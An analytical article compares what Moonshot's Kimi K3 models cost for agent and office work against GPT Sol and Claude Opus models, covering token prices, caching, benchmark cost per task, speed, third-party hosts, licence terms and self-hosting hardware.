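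Headline prices now understate how much the Kimi models cost for agent work relative to their rivals, because OpenAI and Anthropic have cut their cached input prices more than their other rates. K3.1 Pro has the same input and output prices as GPT-6.2 Sol, but Dubach's session would cost 37% more on K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro's headline rates are half those of Opus 5.5, but the session would cost more than two-thirds as much. The session now costs $7.19 on the original K3, slightly more than the $7.00 it costs on Opus 5.5. Charges for writing to the cache could reverse that order by adding as much as 69 cents to the Opus total.

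Moonshot still has a price advantage on long prompts because it charges the same rate for K3.1 Pro at any length. For long prompts, OpenAI doubled GPT-6 Sol's input price to $4 and raised its output price by half, to $15. If GPT-6.2 Sol has the same surcharge, K3.1 Pro costs half as much for input and two-thirds as much for output for prompts over 272,000 tokens.

The comparison with Sol has also changed since August, because Sol is no longer OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as its flagship in June, but in September it added a more expensive model, Astra, above Sol. It now describes GPT-6.2 Sol as a model for everyday work. K3.1 Pro costs the same as the current Sol but a quarter as much as the current flagship, so anyone updating Nikkei's ratio has to choose which of the two to compare it with. The lower price doesn't mean the newer Sol is weaker. OpenAI reported that the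 earlier GPT-6 Sol was already substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCode, a programming test.

It is unclear whether OpenAI extended the promotion on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI guaranteed the $4/$20 price only until 21 November, and Willison still gave that price on 17 November. If the price has gone back to $5/$30, K3's output price is again "about half" of GPT-5.6 Sol's, as Nikkei reported. But few new customers would have reason to pay $5/$30, because GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2/$10.

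## Cost per task: tokens used, quality and time

List prices are per token, but two models rarely use the same number of tokens for the same work. When Artificial Analysis ran the models through its main set of tests in July, K3 cost 90% as much per task as Sol, although its list prices were only 50–60% of Sol's. K3 cost 46% as much per task as Opus 5, less than the 60% its list prices would suggest.

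### Tokens multiplied by price

As a formula, the token bill for a task is:

cost per task = (new input × input price) + (cached input × cached-input price) + (output × output price)

Output includes reasoning tokens. For Sol and Opus 5, the charge for storing text in the cache adds a fourth item.

Suppose one model costs $30 per million output tokens and uses 10,000 to solve a problem, while another costs $15 per million and uses 20,000. Ignoring input tokens, solving the problem costs 30 cents with either model. If the second model used 30,000 tokens, it would cost 45 cents.

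Dividing the more expensive model's token price by the cheaper model's gives the multiple of tokens the cheaper model can use before it loses its cost advantage. At early-August prices, K3 could use up to twice as many output tokens as Sol and 1.67 times as many input tokens. Against Opus 5, the limit was 1.67 times for every kind of token. OpenAI's price cut on 21 August lowered the limit against Sol to 1.33 times.

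### Why token counts differ

Reasoning effort can change a bill by more than any price difference between Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Willison asked all three GPT-5.6 models, at every effort level, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The cheapest drawing, from Luna with no reasoning, cost 0.71 cents. The most expensive, from Sol at max effort, cost 48.55 cents, 68 times as much. Sol's list price was then five times Luna's, so the remaining factor of about 14 came from using more tokens.

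Opus 5 has a similar range. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model generated around eight times as many output tokens at max effort as at low effort in GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. The default effort level is high, two levels below max. Anthropic's *Migration guide* recommends max only where ability matters more than cost, because the extra tokens may bring little improvement and the model can overthink simple tasks. Lowering the effort reduces the reasoning but doesn't reliably shorten the answer.

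With each extra turn, an agent re-reads the text from earlier turns as well as producing more output. If every turn adds the same amount of text, an agent that takes *n* turns re-reads *n*(*n* − 1)/2 times that amount, so doubling the turns roughly quadruples the re-reading. In AA-Briefcase, K3 averaged 83 turns per task and Sol 50. If each turn added 3,000 tokens (an invented figure), K3 would re-read 10.2 million tokens and Sol 3.7 million. At the early-August rates for cached input, that would cost $3.06 on K3 and $1.84 on Sol, even though K3's rate was 40% lower.

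Models can also take more turns at higher effort settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 took around six times as many turns on GDPval-AA at max effort as at low effort.

The same text also comes to a different number of tokens on different models, because each developer bills by its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Opus 5 uses the tokenizer Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7. According to the migration guide, it produces 1 to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text as the tokenizer of earlier Claude models, depending on the content. Anthropic kept its input rate at $5 per million tokens, but text that used to come to a million tokens could now cost as much as $6.75.

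The Decoder noted that cost per task rose 30–40% from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. The new tokenizer probably explains part of that rise, but it may not explain all of it, because Opus 4.7 also reasoned more at higher effort levels, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*.

Anthropic's range compares two of its own tokenizers, so it doesn't show how Opus 5's token counts compare with K3's. A difference between them could still have a large effect on cost. If a contract came to 20,000 tokens on K3 and 27,000 on Opus 5, reading it would cost 6 cents and 13.5 cents respectively. K3 would then cost 44% as much for the same text, compared with 60% as much per token. A company can check this before it switches by running a sample of its documents through both tokenizers. Anthropic's API includes a token-counting function.

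Measured costs per task already include the tokenizer's effect. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis combines the token counts that each provider reports with regular measurements of how much of each model's input comes from its cache.

### The July index

Artificial Analysis made its July measurements with version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index. Half of that version's score came from professional work, command-line tasks and customer support for a bank, and the rest from science, coding, long documents and factual knowledge. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task in June, it divided the total cost of running the tests by the number of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* now describes cost per task as an average weighted by each test's weight in the index.

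| Model at max effort | List price | Score | Cost per task | K3's cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3/$15 | 57 | $0.94 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5/$30 | 59 | $1.04 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5/$25 | 56 | $1.80 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5/$25 | 61 | $2.03 | 46% |

The K3 and Opus 4.8 figures come from the K3 results that Artificial Analysis (2026) published the day after the launch. *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) has the Sol figures, and the company added Opus 5 on 24 July.

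The table also implies that K3 used roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as Sol, valued at Sol's rates. At those rates, K3's tokens would have cost between $1.57 (if all had been input) and $1.88 (if all had been output), compared with $1.04 for Sol's. The extra tokens cancelled nearly all of the savings from K3's lower prices. Sol averaged 15,000 output tokens per task, fewer than most models with similar scores.

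K3's tokens would have cost $1.57 at Opus 5's rates. Opus 5's bill, including charges for storing text in the cache, was $2.03, about 30% more. On this measure, Nikkei's "about half" describes K3's cost relative to Opus 5 better than its cost relative to Sol.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put Sol's cost higher, at $1.54 per task. If K3's cost was still $0.94, that would be 61% of Sol's. But Artificial Analysis gave $1.04 for Sol both at Sol's launch and when it tested K3, so $1.04 is the safer figure for July.

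### The September index

In September, Artificial Analysis made the index harder. According to its announcement, version 4.3 includes AA-Briefcase, weighted at 15%, and new tests of command-line work and business software. K3's cost per task rose from $0.94 to $2.00 although Moonshot had not changed its prices, so costs from the two versions are not comparable.

The September results cover several effort levels, which the July comparison did not. They use Sol's reduced price of $4/$20.

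| Model and effort | Score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, low | 30 | 12,000 | $1.15 | 5.6 |
| Kimi K3, max | 44 | 48,000 | $2.00 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 34 | 4,000 | $0.26 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 39 | 8,000 | $0.50 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 42 | 13,000 | $0.81 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 44 | 20,000 | $1.18 | 5.5 |
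| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 47 | 29,000 | $1.99 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 39 | 15,000 | $1.10 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, medium | 45 | 29,000 | $2.19 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 48 | 46,000 | $3.61 | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 51 | 73,000 | $5.86 | 13.4 |

The K3 and Sol rows come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the Opus 5 rows come from its *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*, which uses a slightly later version of the index (4.3.2). K3 at max effort has the same score and cost in both comparisons.

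At max effort, K3 and Sol cost almost exactly the same, and Sol scored three points higher. Sol at xhigh effort matched K3's max-effort score of 44 for $1.18, so K3 cost 69% more for the same result. The gap was widest at low effort, where K3 cost more than four times as much as Sol and scored lower. Sol at xhigh cost about as much as K3 at low effort and scored 14 points higher.

OpenAI's price cut accounts for only part of this. At $5/$30, the tokens Sol used would have cost about $2.63 at max effort, $1.58 at xhigh and $0.35 at low. K3 at max effort would have cost 76% as much as Sol at max, but 27% more than Sol at xhigh. These estimates multiply Sol's output tokens by $20 per million to get the output share of each bill, and count the rest as input.

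K3's low setting saves less than its name suggests because it mainly affects output. Of the $1.15, about 18 cents is for the 12,000 output tokens and about 97 cents is for input. K3's low-effort results are also less certain than the others. Version 4.3.2 lists an estimated score of 34 for that setting, instead of 30, and doesn't list a cost.

K3's cost advantage over Opus 5 depended almost entirely on Opus 5's effort setting. K3 at max effort cost 34% as much as Opus 5 at max, 55% as much as Opus 5 at high, its default, and 91% as much as Opus 5 at medium. At medium, Opus 5 scored a point higher than K3 and took about a quarter of the time. Customers who leave Opus 5 on its default would see a saving close to the one Nikkei reported if they switched to K3, but those who lower it to medium would save very little.

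### Long office tasks

AA-Briefcase tests the kind of work companies buy the most expensive models for. Its 91 tasks, all private, are spread across four simulated projects in data science, product management, banking and heavy industry. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes nearly 2,000 source files, including thousands of emails and chat messages that sometimes contradict each other. The agent has up to 500 turns to find what it needs and produce a spreadsheet, presentation or report.

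Artificial Analysis uses AI judges to grade the results. The judges check whether each submission meets each requirement in a rubric. They also compare pairs of submissions to decide which has the better analysis and which looks more professional. An Elo rating, as in chess, combines everything into one number.

| Model and effort | Elo | Cost per task | Minutes | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1543 | $10.57 | 56.4 | 83 |
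| Claude Opus 5, high | 1606 | $10.41 | 25.7 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 1693 | $14.26 | 34.3 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 1720 | $17.79 | 36.2 | 103 |

Artificial Analysis published the K3 results in *Kimi K3* (2026) and the Opus 5 results in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), both in July. K3 cost 59% as much per task as Opus 5 at max effort, almost exactly the ratio of their list prices. But Opus 5 at its default setting cost 16 cents less per task than K3 and took less than half the time. Its work also scored 63 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 59% of direct comparisons.

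K3 was also more expensive and slower than Opus 4.8, which took 24.1 minutes per task. But K3's work was much better than that of Opus 4.8, which scored 1347.

Input accounted for $8.77 of K3's bill, or 83%, and output for only about $1.80. Most of the input was presumably source files and earlier steps that K3 read repeatedly. A company could cut the input cost without switching to a cheaper model by giving the agent fewer irrelevant files or having the software summarise earlier steps.

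We can only estimate Sol's bill from its 50 turns. K3 took 1.66 times as many turns, and its input cost about 60% as much per token, so the two bills would have been about the same if both models used the same average number of tokens per turn. If the record had grown steadily with each turn, as in the earlier example, K3 would have re-read 2.8 times as much text, and Sol would have been clearly cheaper, though its surcharge on long prompts could have reversed that. K3's lower price probably saved its users little or nothing compared with Sol at $5/$30.

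K3's work was more accurate than Sol's. K3 met 51% of the rubric's requirements, compared with 41.8% for Sol at max effort, and its overall Elo was 42 points higher. Sol's documents looked better, with a presentation rating of 1660 against K3's 1471.

### The cost of an acceptable result

A cheap attempt that fails isn't worth much, so a buyer needs to know the cost of a result that is good enough to use. If a customer can recognise a failure and try again, that cost is:

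cost per acceptable result = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a paper on the economics of language models, uses this definition. The customer always pays *c* for the first attempt. If the success rate is *p*, that attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and the customer starts again with the same expected cost, *E*. So *E* = *c* + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = *c*/*p*. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and one that never succeeds has an infinite expected cost.

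In the July index, K3 cost $0.94 per attempt and Sol cost $1.04. If K3 succeeded at 60% of a company's tasks and Sol at 75% (invented rates), an acceptable result would cost $1.57 on K3 ($0.94 ÷ 0.60) and $1.39 on Sol ($1.04 ÷ 0.75). K3 would have to succeed at more than 68% of the tasks for its lower cost per attempt to make it cheaper per acceptable result.

The difference grows if someone has to check each attempt. Five minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour adds $5 per attempt, which raises the cost to $9.90 on K3 and $8.05 on Sol. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* argues that an expensive model can be the best value even for routine work if it gets the answer right the first time and so saves retries and review. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, but the arithmetic supports it when the expensive model succeeds more often.

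Whether Sol succeeds more often than K3 depends on the work. In August, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, reported that K3 had passed 57 of 63 runs (90%) of its coding test, compared with 58 for Opus 5. Sol passed 84%. At these success rates, failed attempts add little to any model's cost, so K3 keeps most of its price advantage.

The data company Snorkel AI tested K3 and Sol on 122 harder professional tasks for its *Knowledge Work* ranking. K3 at max effort passed 43 tasks (35.2%) and Sol passed 37 (30.3%). K3 generated 7.5 million output tokens and Sol 3.1 million. At early-August list prices, the output cost $112.50 on K3 and $93 on Sol, or $2.62 and $2.51 per task passed. K3's output cost more in total because it used 2.4 times as many tokens at half the price per token, but its higher pass rate nearly closed the gap in cost per task passed.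 At Sol's later price of $20 per million output tokens, its cost per task passed falls to $1.68. These amounts exclude the cost of input tokens.

Sol did best in Google's test of Android programming. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* gives success rates of 19.3% for Sol, 16.7% for Opus 5 and 12.0% for K3 over 30 tasks. A full run cost $235.80 on Sol and $861.40 on Opus 5, or about $41 and $172 per solved task. To match Sol's cost per solved task, K3 would have had to cost no more than 62% as much per run. The success rates are imprecise because there were so few tasks. Google gives ranges of 7.3% to 32% for Sol and 3.3% to 22% for K3, so the order could be different on another set of tasks.

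### Why a rubric score is not a success rate

K3's rubric score of 51% in AA-Briefcase is the share of individual requirements it met, not the share of tasks it completed. Dividing its cost of $10.57 per task by that score gives $20.73, but this is not the cost of an acceptable result. A report could meet most of the requirements by having the right format, sources and structure, yet be unusable to the client because its conclusion is wrong.

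When Artificial Analysis launched the test in June, Claude Fable 5 had the best rubric score of any model but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. Dividing its cost by 3% would also be misleading, because many companies would accept a report with one minor omission or pay someone to correct it. A useful success rate needs a threshold based on what the buyer would accept.

The gap between K3 and Sol depends heavily on whether a test gives partial credit. In Google's Android test, Sol solved about 60% more tasks than K3, but the two were almost level when Google measured how close each attempt came to a complete solution, with K3 at 72.8% and Sol at 74.3%. In Snorkel's test, partial credit exaggerated K3's lead. K3 scored 63% and Sol 48.4%, a much larger gap than in the share of tasks each passed.

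Retrying may also help less than the formula predicts, because the formula treats attempts as independent. Under that assumption, a model with a 50% success rate will usually succeed within a few tries. But a model that overlooks a requirement buried in an old email may overlook it again on the next try. If a model always solves half of a company's tasks and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%, but retrying will not finish the second half. The company will have to give those tasks to another model or a person.

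### Waiting time

K3's slowness costs nothing if a job runs overnight, but it can cost more than the tokens if an employee has to wait for the result. In AA-Briefcase, K3 cost $7.22 less per task than Opus 5 at max effort but took 20.2 minutes longer. That saving covers the delay only if waiting costs the company less than about $21 an hour, before accounting for the better quality of Opus 5's work. Compared with Opus 5 at high effort, K3 took half an hour longer and saved nothing.

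Models spend most of that time generating text. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that running tools took only about 12% of the time in AA-Briefcase, and that the rest depended on how much a model wrote, how many turns it took and how fast it ran. K3 did poorly on all three. In the September comparison, it generated 36 tokens per second, against 65 for Sol at max effort.

The delay is much smaller for a single question. At max effort, K3 began its answer after about 61 seconds in that comparison and Sol after 99 seconds. K3 is slower on agent work, where it uses more tokens over many turns.

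Anthropic's Fast mode offers 2.5 times the speed at twice the price, which would add $10.41 to the cost of an AA-Briefcase task at high effort. If tools take 12% of the 25.7 minutes and the rest speeds up as advertised, the task would finish about 13.6 minutes sooner. Fast mode is then worth buying when an hour of waiting costs more than about $46, which is less than many companies pay for an hour of a skilled employee's time.

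### Errors that nobody notices

The formula for an acceptable result assumes that the customer spots every failure. When an error goes unnoticed, the customer pays for its consequences instead of another attempt, and fixing them can cost far more than the tokens. In the July index, K3 cost 10 cents less per task than Sol, which saves $1,000 over 10,000 tasks. If an undetected error costs $500 to put right, two more undetected errors on K3 than on Sol would cancel that saving. This is a difference in error rate of 0.02 percentage points, which is too small for any of these tests to measure.

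K3 often gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In July, Artificial Analysis tested it on difficult factual questions, and it answered 46% correctly. It gave wrong answers to 51% of the rest, or about 28 in every 100 questions overall. K2.6's rate was lower, at 39%, but Opus 5's was 50%, so paying more for Opus 5 would hardly have lowered the rate.

In legal work, a buyer can't tolerate such errors. Artificial Analysis runs a test of 120 legal tasks developed with Harvey, a legal AI company. Work that contains a serious invented claim earns no credit, even if it meets every other requirement, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* page. K3 scored 5.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*. If that were its chance of success on each attempt, a law firm would need 19 attempts on average to get one usable document, and a lawyer would have to check each one.

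## What other companies charge to run Kimi K3

By early October 2026, 20 companies besides Moonshot were selling access to K3, and one of them charged 40% less than Moonshot for every kind of token. At that host, K3 cost 36% as much as Claude Opus 5, compared with the 60% that Nikkei reported. But some of the cheapest hosts were slow or often unavailable, and some hosts charged more than Moonshot for cached input, which was the largest cost in Dubach's coding session.

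### Why K3 has many prices

Companies that host K3 set their own prices, although large ones first need an agreement with Moonshot. Companies that resell Sol or Opus 5 depend on OpenAI or Anthropic for the model, so their prices tend to follow the developer's.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells all three GPT-5.6 models through Bedrock, its model-hosting service, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). OpenAI cut its prices by up to 80% in July, and Bedrock also cut its prices by up to 80%, according to AI Radar's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models*. A reseller can still run a promotion, as Vercel did when it sold Sol at half price. K3's hosts can also compete by finding cheaper ways to run the model.

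### How a host makes money

A host pays for accelerators by the hour and sells tokens. Its main cost is therefore:

cost per million tokens = hourly price of an accelerator ÷ millions of tokens it processes per hour

The host can generate more tokens by processing many customers' requests together. An accelerator has to read the model's parameters from memory each time it generates a token, and one reading can serve many requests. But each customer's answer then arrives more slowly.

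SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* measured this trade-off in July and August on Nvidia's B200 accelerator. The costs below assume $1.73 an hour per accelerator, the research firm's estimate for the largest cloud companies.

| Speed for each user, tokens per second | Total tokens per second per accelerator | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6,192 | $0.08 |
| 50 | 3,976 | $0.12 |
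| 100 | 2,384 | $0.20 |
| 200 | 976 | $0.49 |

When each user gets 50 tokens per second, one accelerator processes 14.3 million tokens an hour. At $1.73 an hour for the accelerator, that works out to 12 cents per million tokens. A host that rents at the retail rate of $2.60 an hour pays 18 cents. The cost also varies by chip, from 8 cents on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 to 26 cents on AMD's MI355X at the same speed, according to SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3*.

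These costs aren't comparable with K3's much higher output price of $15, because SemiAnalysis counts input tokens as well as output. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* explains that the test replays the work of coding agents and that most of each request comes from the cache. Dubach's session is a better comparison because it was the same kind of work. It cost $7.19 for 13.72 million tokens of all kinds, an average of 52 cents per million.

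A host charging Moonshot's prices would collect 52 cents for that session and, at 50 tokens per second, spend 12 to 18 cents of it on B200 accelerators. The rest would have to cover staff, idle machines, any payment to Moonshot and profit. At 200 tokens per second, the accelerators alone would cost 49 cents. The estimate is rough, since the mix of tokens in SemiAnalysis' test may differ from Dubach's and a real host's machines aren't always busy, but it suggests that a busy host could charge well below $3/$15 without losing money.

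### Prices in October and November

On 5 October, ModelIndex's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) compared 26 K3 services from 21 companies, including Moonshot. Fourteen were cheaper than Moonshot's for input, output or both, seven had the same prices, and four were more expensive.

ModelIndex advertised K3 "from" $0.652 for input and $9.00 for output, but no host offered that combination. Relace charged $0.652 for input and $13.00 for output, while Decart charged $1.80 and $9.00. The table shows selected hosts' prices and what the contract question (20,000 input and 4,000 output tokens) and Dubach's session would cost on each.

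| Host | Input | Cached input | Output | Contract question | Dubach's session | Tokens per second | Uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relace | $0.652 | $0.45 | $13.00 | 6.5 cents | $7.35 | 150 | 90.1% |
| InferenceNet | $0.67 | $0.22 | $14.00 | 6.9 cents | $4.46 | 7 | 99.8% |
| Decart | $1.80 | $0.18 | $9.00 | 7.2 cents | $4.31 | no figure | 97.7% |
| Makora | $2.04 | $0.204 | $12.75 | 9.2 cents | $5.10 | 56 | 98.4% |
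| Moonshot | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | 12.0 cents | $7.19 | 43 | 100.0% |
| Parasail | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | 12.0 cents | $7.19 | 235 | 99.0% |
| Fireworks, US only | $4.50 | $0.45 | $22.50 | 18.0 cents | $10.78 | no figure | 100.0% |

All of Decart's rates were 60% of Moonshot's. They were 36% of Opus 5's rates and between 30% and 36% of GPT-5.6 Sol's at the early-August prices on which Nikkei based its claim. By October, GPT-5.6 Sol's price had fallen to $4/$20, and Decart's K3 cost 45% as much. Decart's K3 cost 90% as much as the newer GPT-6 Sol, which was priced at $2/$10.

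Relace had the lowest input price on the list, but Dubach's session would have cost slightly more there than at Moonshot because 95% of the session's input was cached, and Relace charged 50% more than Moonshot for cached input. The contract question uses no cached input, so it cost just over half as much at Relace as at Moonshot.

Hosts kept cutting input prices. By mid-November, the marketplace OpenRouter listed 28 K3 services from 19 hosts, with input as low as $0.153. One service charged $0.276 for input, $0.13 for cached input and $9.60 for output, according to OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page for K3. At those rates, Dubach's session would cost $2.66, compared with $3.50 on GPT-6.2 Sol. At Moonshot's own price, the same session costs twice as much on K3 as on GPT-6.2 Sol, so the choice of host can determine which model is cheaper.

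Many customers didn't choose the cheapest host. Services charging exactly $3/$15 handled about 45% of the K3 tokens on OpenRouter, and the busiest service was one of them.

Doubleword charges $1.50/$7.50 for K3 if the customer can wait up to 24 hours for results. This is half of Moonshot's standard price and less than Moonshot's current batch price of $1.80/$9. It is 60% of Opus 5's batch price and 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's after the August cut. Doubleword also offers an intermediate service at $2.15/$11.25 and a limited amount of immediate processing at $3/$15.

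### Whether every host sells the same K3

The hosts all start with the same weights, but they can run them differently. A common way to cut costs is to store each parameter with fewer bits, which takes less memory but can make the answers less accurate. ModelIndex labelled several cheap services "fp4", meaning four bits per parameter. For K3 that label isn't a concern in itself, because Moonshot trained and released most of the model in a four-bit format, MXFP4, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. Moonshot kept some parts, including the attention layers, at higher precision, and a buyer can't tell from the label whether a host has compressed those too.

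Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares hosts' scores on tool use, difficult exam questions and long documents with those of a reference service. Seven of the ten outside hosts came within two percentage points of the reference. Databricks was lowest, at 95% of the reference score, while Parasail and Together AI reached 101%. A host is unlikely to improve on the original model, so differences of a point or so are probably due to chance.

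Makora scored 99% while charging 32% less than Moonshot for input and 15% less for output, so a lower price doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. Relace, InferenceNet and Decart also have low prices, but they weren't among the hosts tested, so it's less certain that they run the model as well.

Moonshot has its own tool for such checks, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it released with K2.6. In Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company said that users of an earlier model had reported odd benchmark scores. It traced many of them to wrong settings, then found widespread differences between its own service and those of other hosts. The verifier has six parts:

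- a check that the host enforces the correct settings
- a five-minute test of reading text in images
- a test of understanding varied images
- competition maths problems with long answers, which expose memory faults and damage from compression
- a check that the model calls software tools at the right moments and in the right format
- a full programming test, which Moonshot did not release

The whole set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight accelerators each. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard of hosts' results, which would spare buyers from running the tests themselves.

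Speed varied much more than accuracy between providers. In ModelIndex's measurements, InferenceNet's standard service took 58 seconds to begin its reply and then produced 7 tokens per second. The 4,000 tokens of reasoning and answer in the contract example would take more than ten minutes there, compared with about a minute and a half at Moonshot and 18 seconds at Parasail. Parasail charged the same price as Moonshot.

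A few services also restricted the length of requests or the use of tools. Databricks limited requests to 205,000 tokens, about a fifth of K3's normal limit, and InferenceNet's fast service limited them to 250,000, about a quarter. On OpenRouter, two of the 19 hosts did not let K3 use software tools, which agents need.

Relace's uptime of 90.1% would be a serious problem for a company that used no other host. OpenRouter reduces this risk by automatically sending failed requests to another host, but that host won't have the earlier conversation in its cache, so the customer pays the full input rate to process it again.

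Caching also explains much of the difference in what customers pay at hosts with identical prices. On OpenRouter, one host charging $3.00 for input and $0.30 for cached input found 96% of its customers' input in the cache, so they paid an average of $0.41 for input. Another host with the same rates found only 52%, and its customers paid an average of $1.60. Some of that gap may come from the kind of work each host receives rather than how well it manages its cache.

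Cost per task also varies by host. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compared seven hosts at low reasoning effort and listed none below $3/$15. Nebius was the cheapest at $1.81 per task, followed by Databricks at $1.86 and DigitalOcean at $1.93. Nebius was also the fastest, at 3.4 minutes. These costs appear to come from a later version of the index than the $1.15 that Artificial Analysis gave for K3 at low effort in September.

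### What the licence allows

The Kimi K3 License, which Moonshot AI published with the weights, lets anyone use, change and sell copies of the model without paying a fee, subject to two main conditions.

The first condition applies to companies that sell access to language models and give customers meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months, including revenue unrelated to K3, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The condition doesn't apply to companies that only build the model into features of their own products or only pass requests on to another host.

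The second condition requires commercial products that use K3 to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently in their interface if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The licence for K2, released in July 2025, had added only a display requirement of this kind (Willison, 2026).

Neither condition applies to internal use, meaning use that gives no third party access to the model, its output or its capabilities. A bank of any size can run K3 for its own analysts without an agreement. Customers who use K3 through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners" are also exempt.

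The newsletter Interconnected called the $20 million limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot can therefore decide which large companies may host K3 and ask for a share of their revenue. In August, Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's revenue from K3. The companies were still discussing the split, access to data and how to audit the number of tokens sold.

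A 30% share of revenue for Moonshot would raise a host's break-even price by 43%, because the host would keep only 70 cents of each dollar (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). At Moonshot's list prices, Dubach's session brings in 52 cents per million tokens. Moonshot's share would be 16 cents, more than the 12 cents a large cloud company would spend on B200 accelerators. The November service that would have charged $2.66 for the session would bring in 19 cents per million tokens and keep 14, barely enough to cover the accelerators.

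The Chinese IT company Chinasoft International said in July that it had a revenue-sharing deal with Moonshot, and Reuters' sources said that some smaller cloud platforms had signed similar ones. K3 became available on Amazon Bedrock on 18 September, according to Báo Mới's *Amazon Bedrock của AWS chính thức tích hợp mô hình Kimi K3*. Three days later, the Chinese business news service Yicai reported that revenue sharing with overseas cloud companies had taken effect and that Alibaba Cloud had a similar arrangement (吕, 2026, *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*). Neither report gave the percentage.

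It is hard to tell how much these agreements have kept prices up. In October, Bedrock charged $3/$15 and Alibaba 15% more, as one would expect if Moonshot's share left little room for discounts. But hosts may have copied Moonshot's price. DigitalOcean, a listed cloud company with revenue far above the limit, charged about 15% less than Moonshot. If it has the agreement that the licence requires, the terms evidently allow some discount. The largest discounts may come from hosts too small to need an agreement.

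### Paying more to keep data in one place

Some buyers care less about price than about where their data goes and who can see it. Moonshot is based in Beijing, and Reuters reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he might add it to a trade blacklist. An American company may be unable or unwilling to send documents to Moonshot's own service, but it can use the same model on servers in the United States.

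Fireworks charged $4.50/$22.50 to run K3 only in the United States, 50% more than its ordinary price. That made K3 10% cheaper than Opus 5 and 12.5% more expensive than GPT-5.6 Sol after Sol's August price cut. CheaperInference charged 15% more for a promise not to keep customers' data, $2.25/$11.25 instead of $1.95/$9.75.

Large cloud platforms can also appeal to companies that already keep their data there. Bedrock applies the same access controls, encryption and audit records to K3 as to its other models, according to Báo Mới, and it charged Moonshot's list price. Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for businesses, began offering K3 to selected customers in September (Snowflake, 2026). European buyers had less choice on OpenRouter, which could not guarantee that K3 requests would stay within the EU.

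Companies that don't want to share machines with other customers can rent dedicated ones from CoreWeave, which runs K3 on Nvidia GB300 systems. CoreWeave charges by the accelerator-hour instead of by the token, so customers also pay for hours when the machines are idle.

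## What it costs to run Kimi K3 on one's own hardware

Running K3 exactly as Moonshot published it requires at least eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, which ASCII.jp estimated would cost more than ¥100 million. Nikkei's figure of "millions to tens of millions of yen" is too low for buying that hardware, but it matches the cost of renting it for a few days to about a year. It may also match the price of a cheaper server for running a compressed copy of the model. The yen amounts below use the August exchange rate of about ¥160 to the dollar.

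### Why the model takes up 1.56 terabytes

At 4 bits (half a byte) each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1,400 gigabytes (GB). Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out accelerators, measured the actual download at 1,560.94 GB.

Part of the difference comes from the number format. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the format uses an 8-bit scaling value for every 32 parameters to set their range. This adds a quarter of a bit per parameter. The rest comes from the parts that Moonshot kept at higher precision, which include the attention layers and, according to SemiAnalysis, two "shared" experts that process every token.

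qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, a download page for compressed copies of K3, counts 2,723 billion parameters in the other experts. The rest of the calculation follows from that number and the size of the download:

| Part of the model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2,723 billion | 4 | 1,362 GB |
| Scaling values for the experts | | 0.25 | 85 GB |
| Everything else | about 57 billion | 16 | 114 GB |
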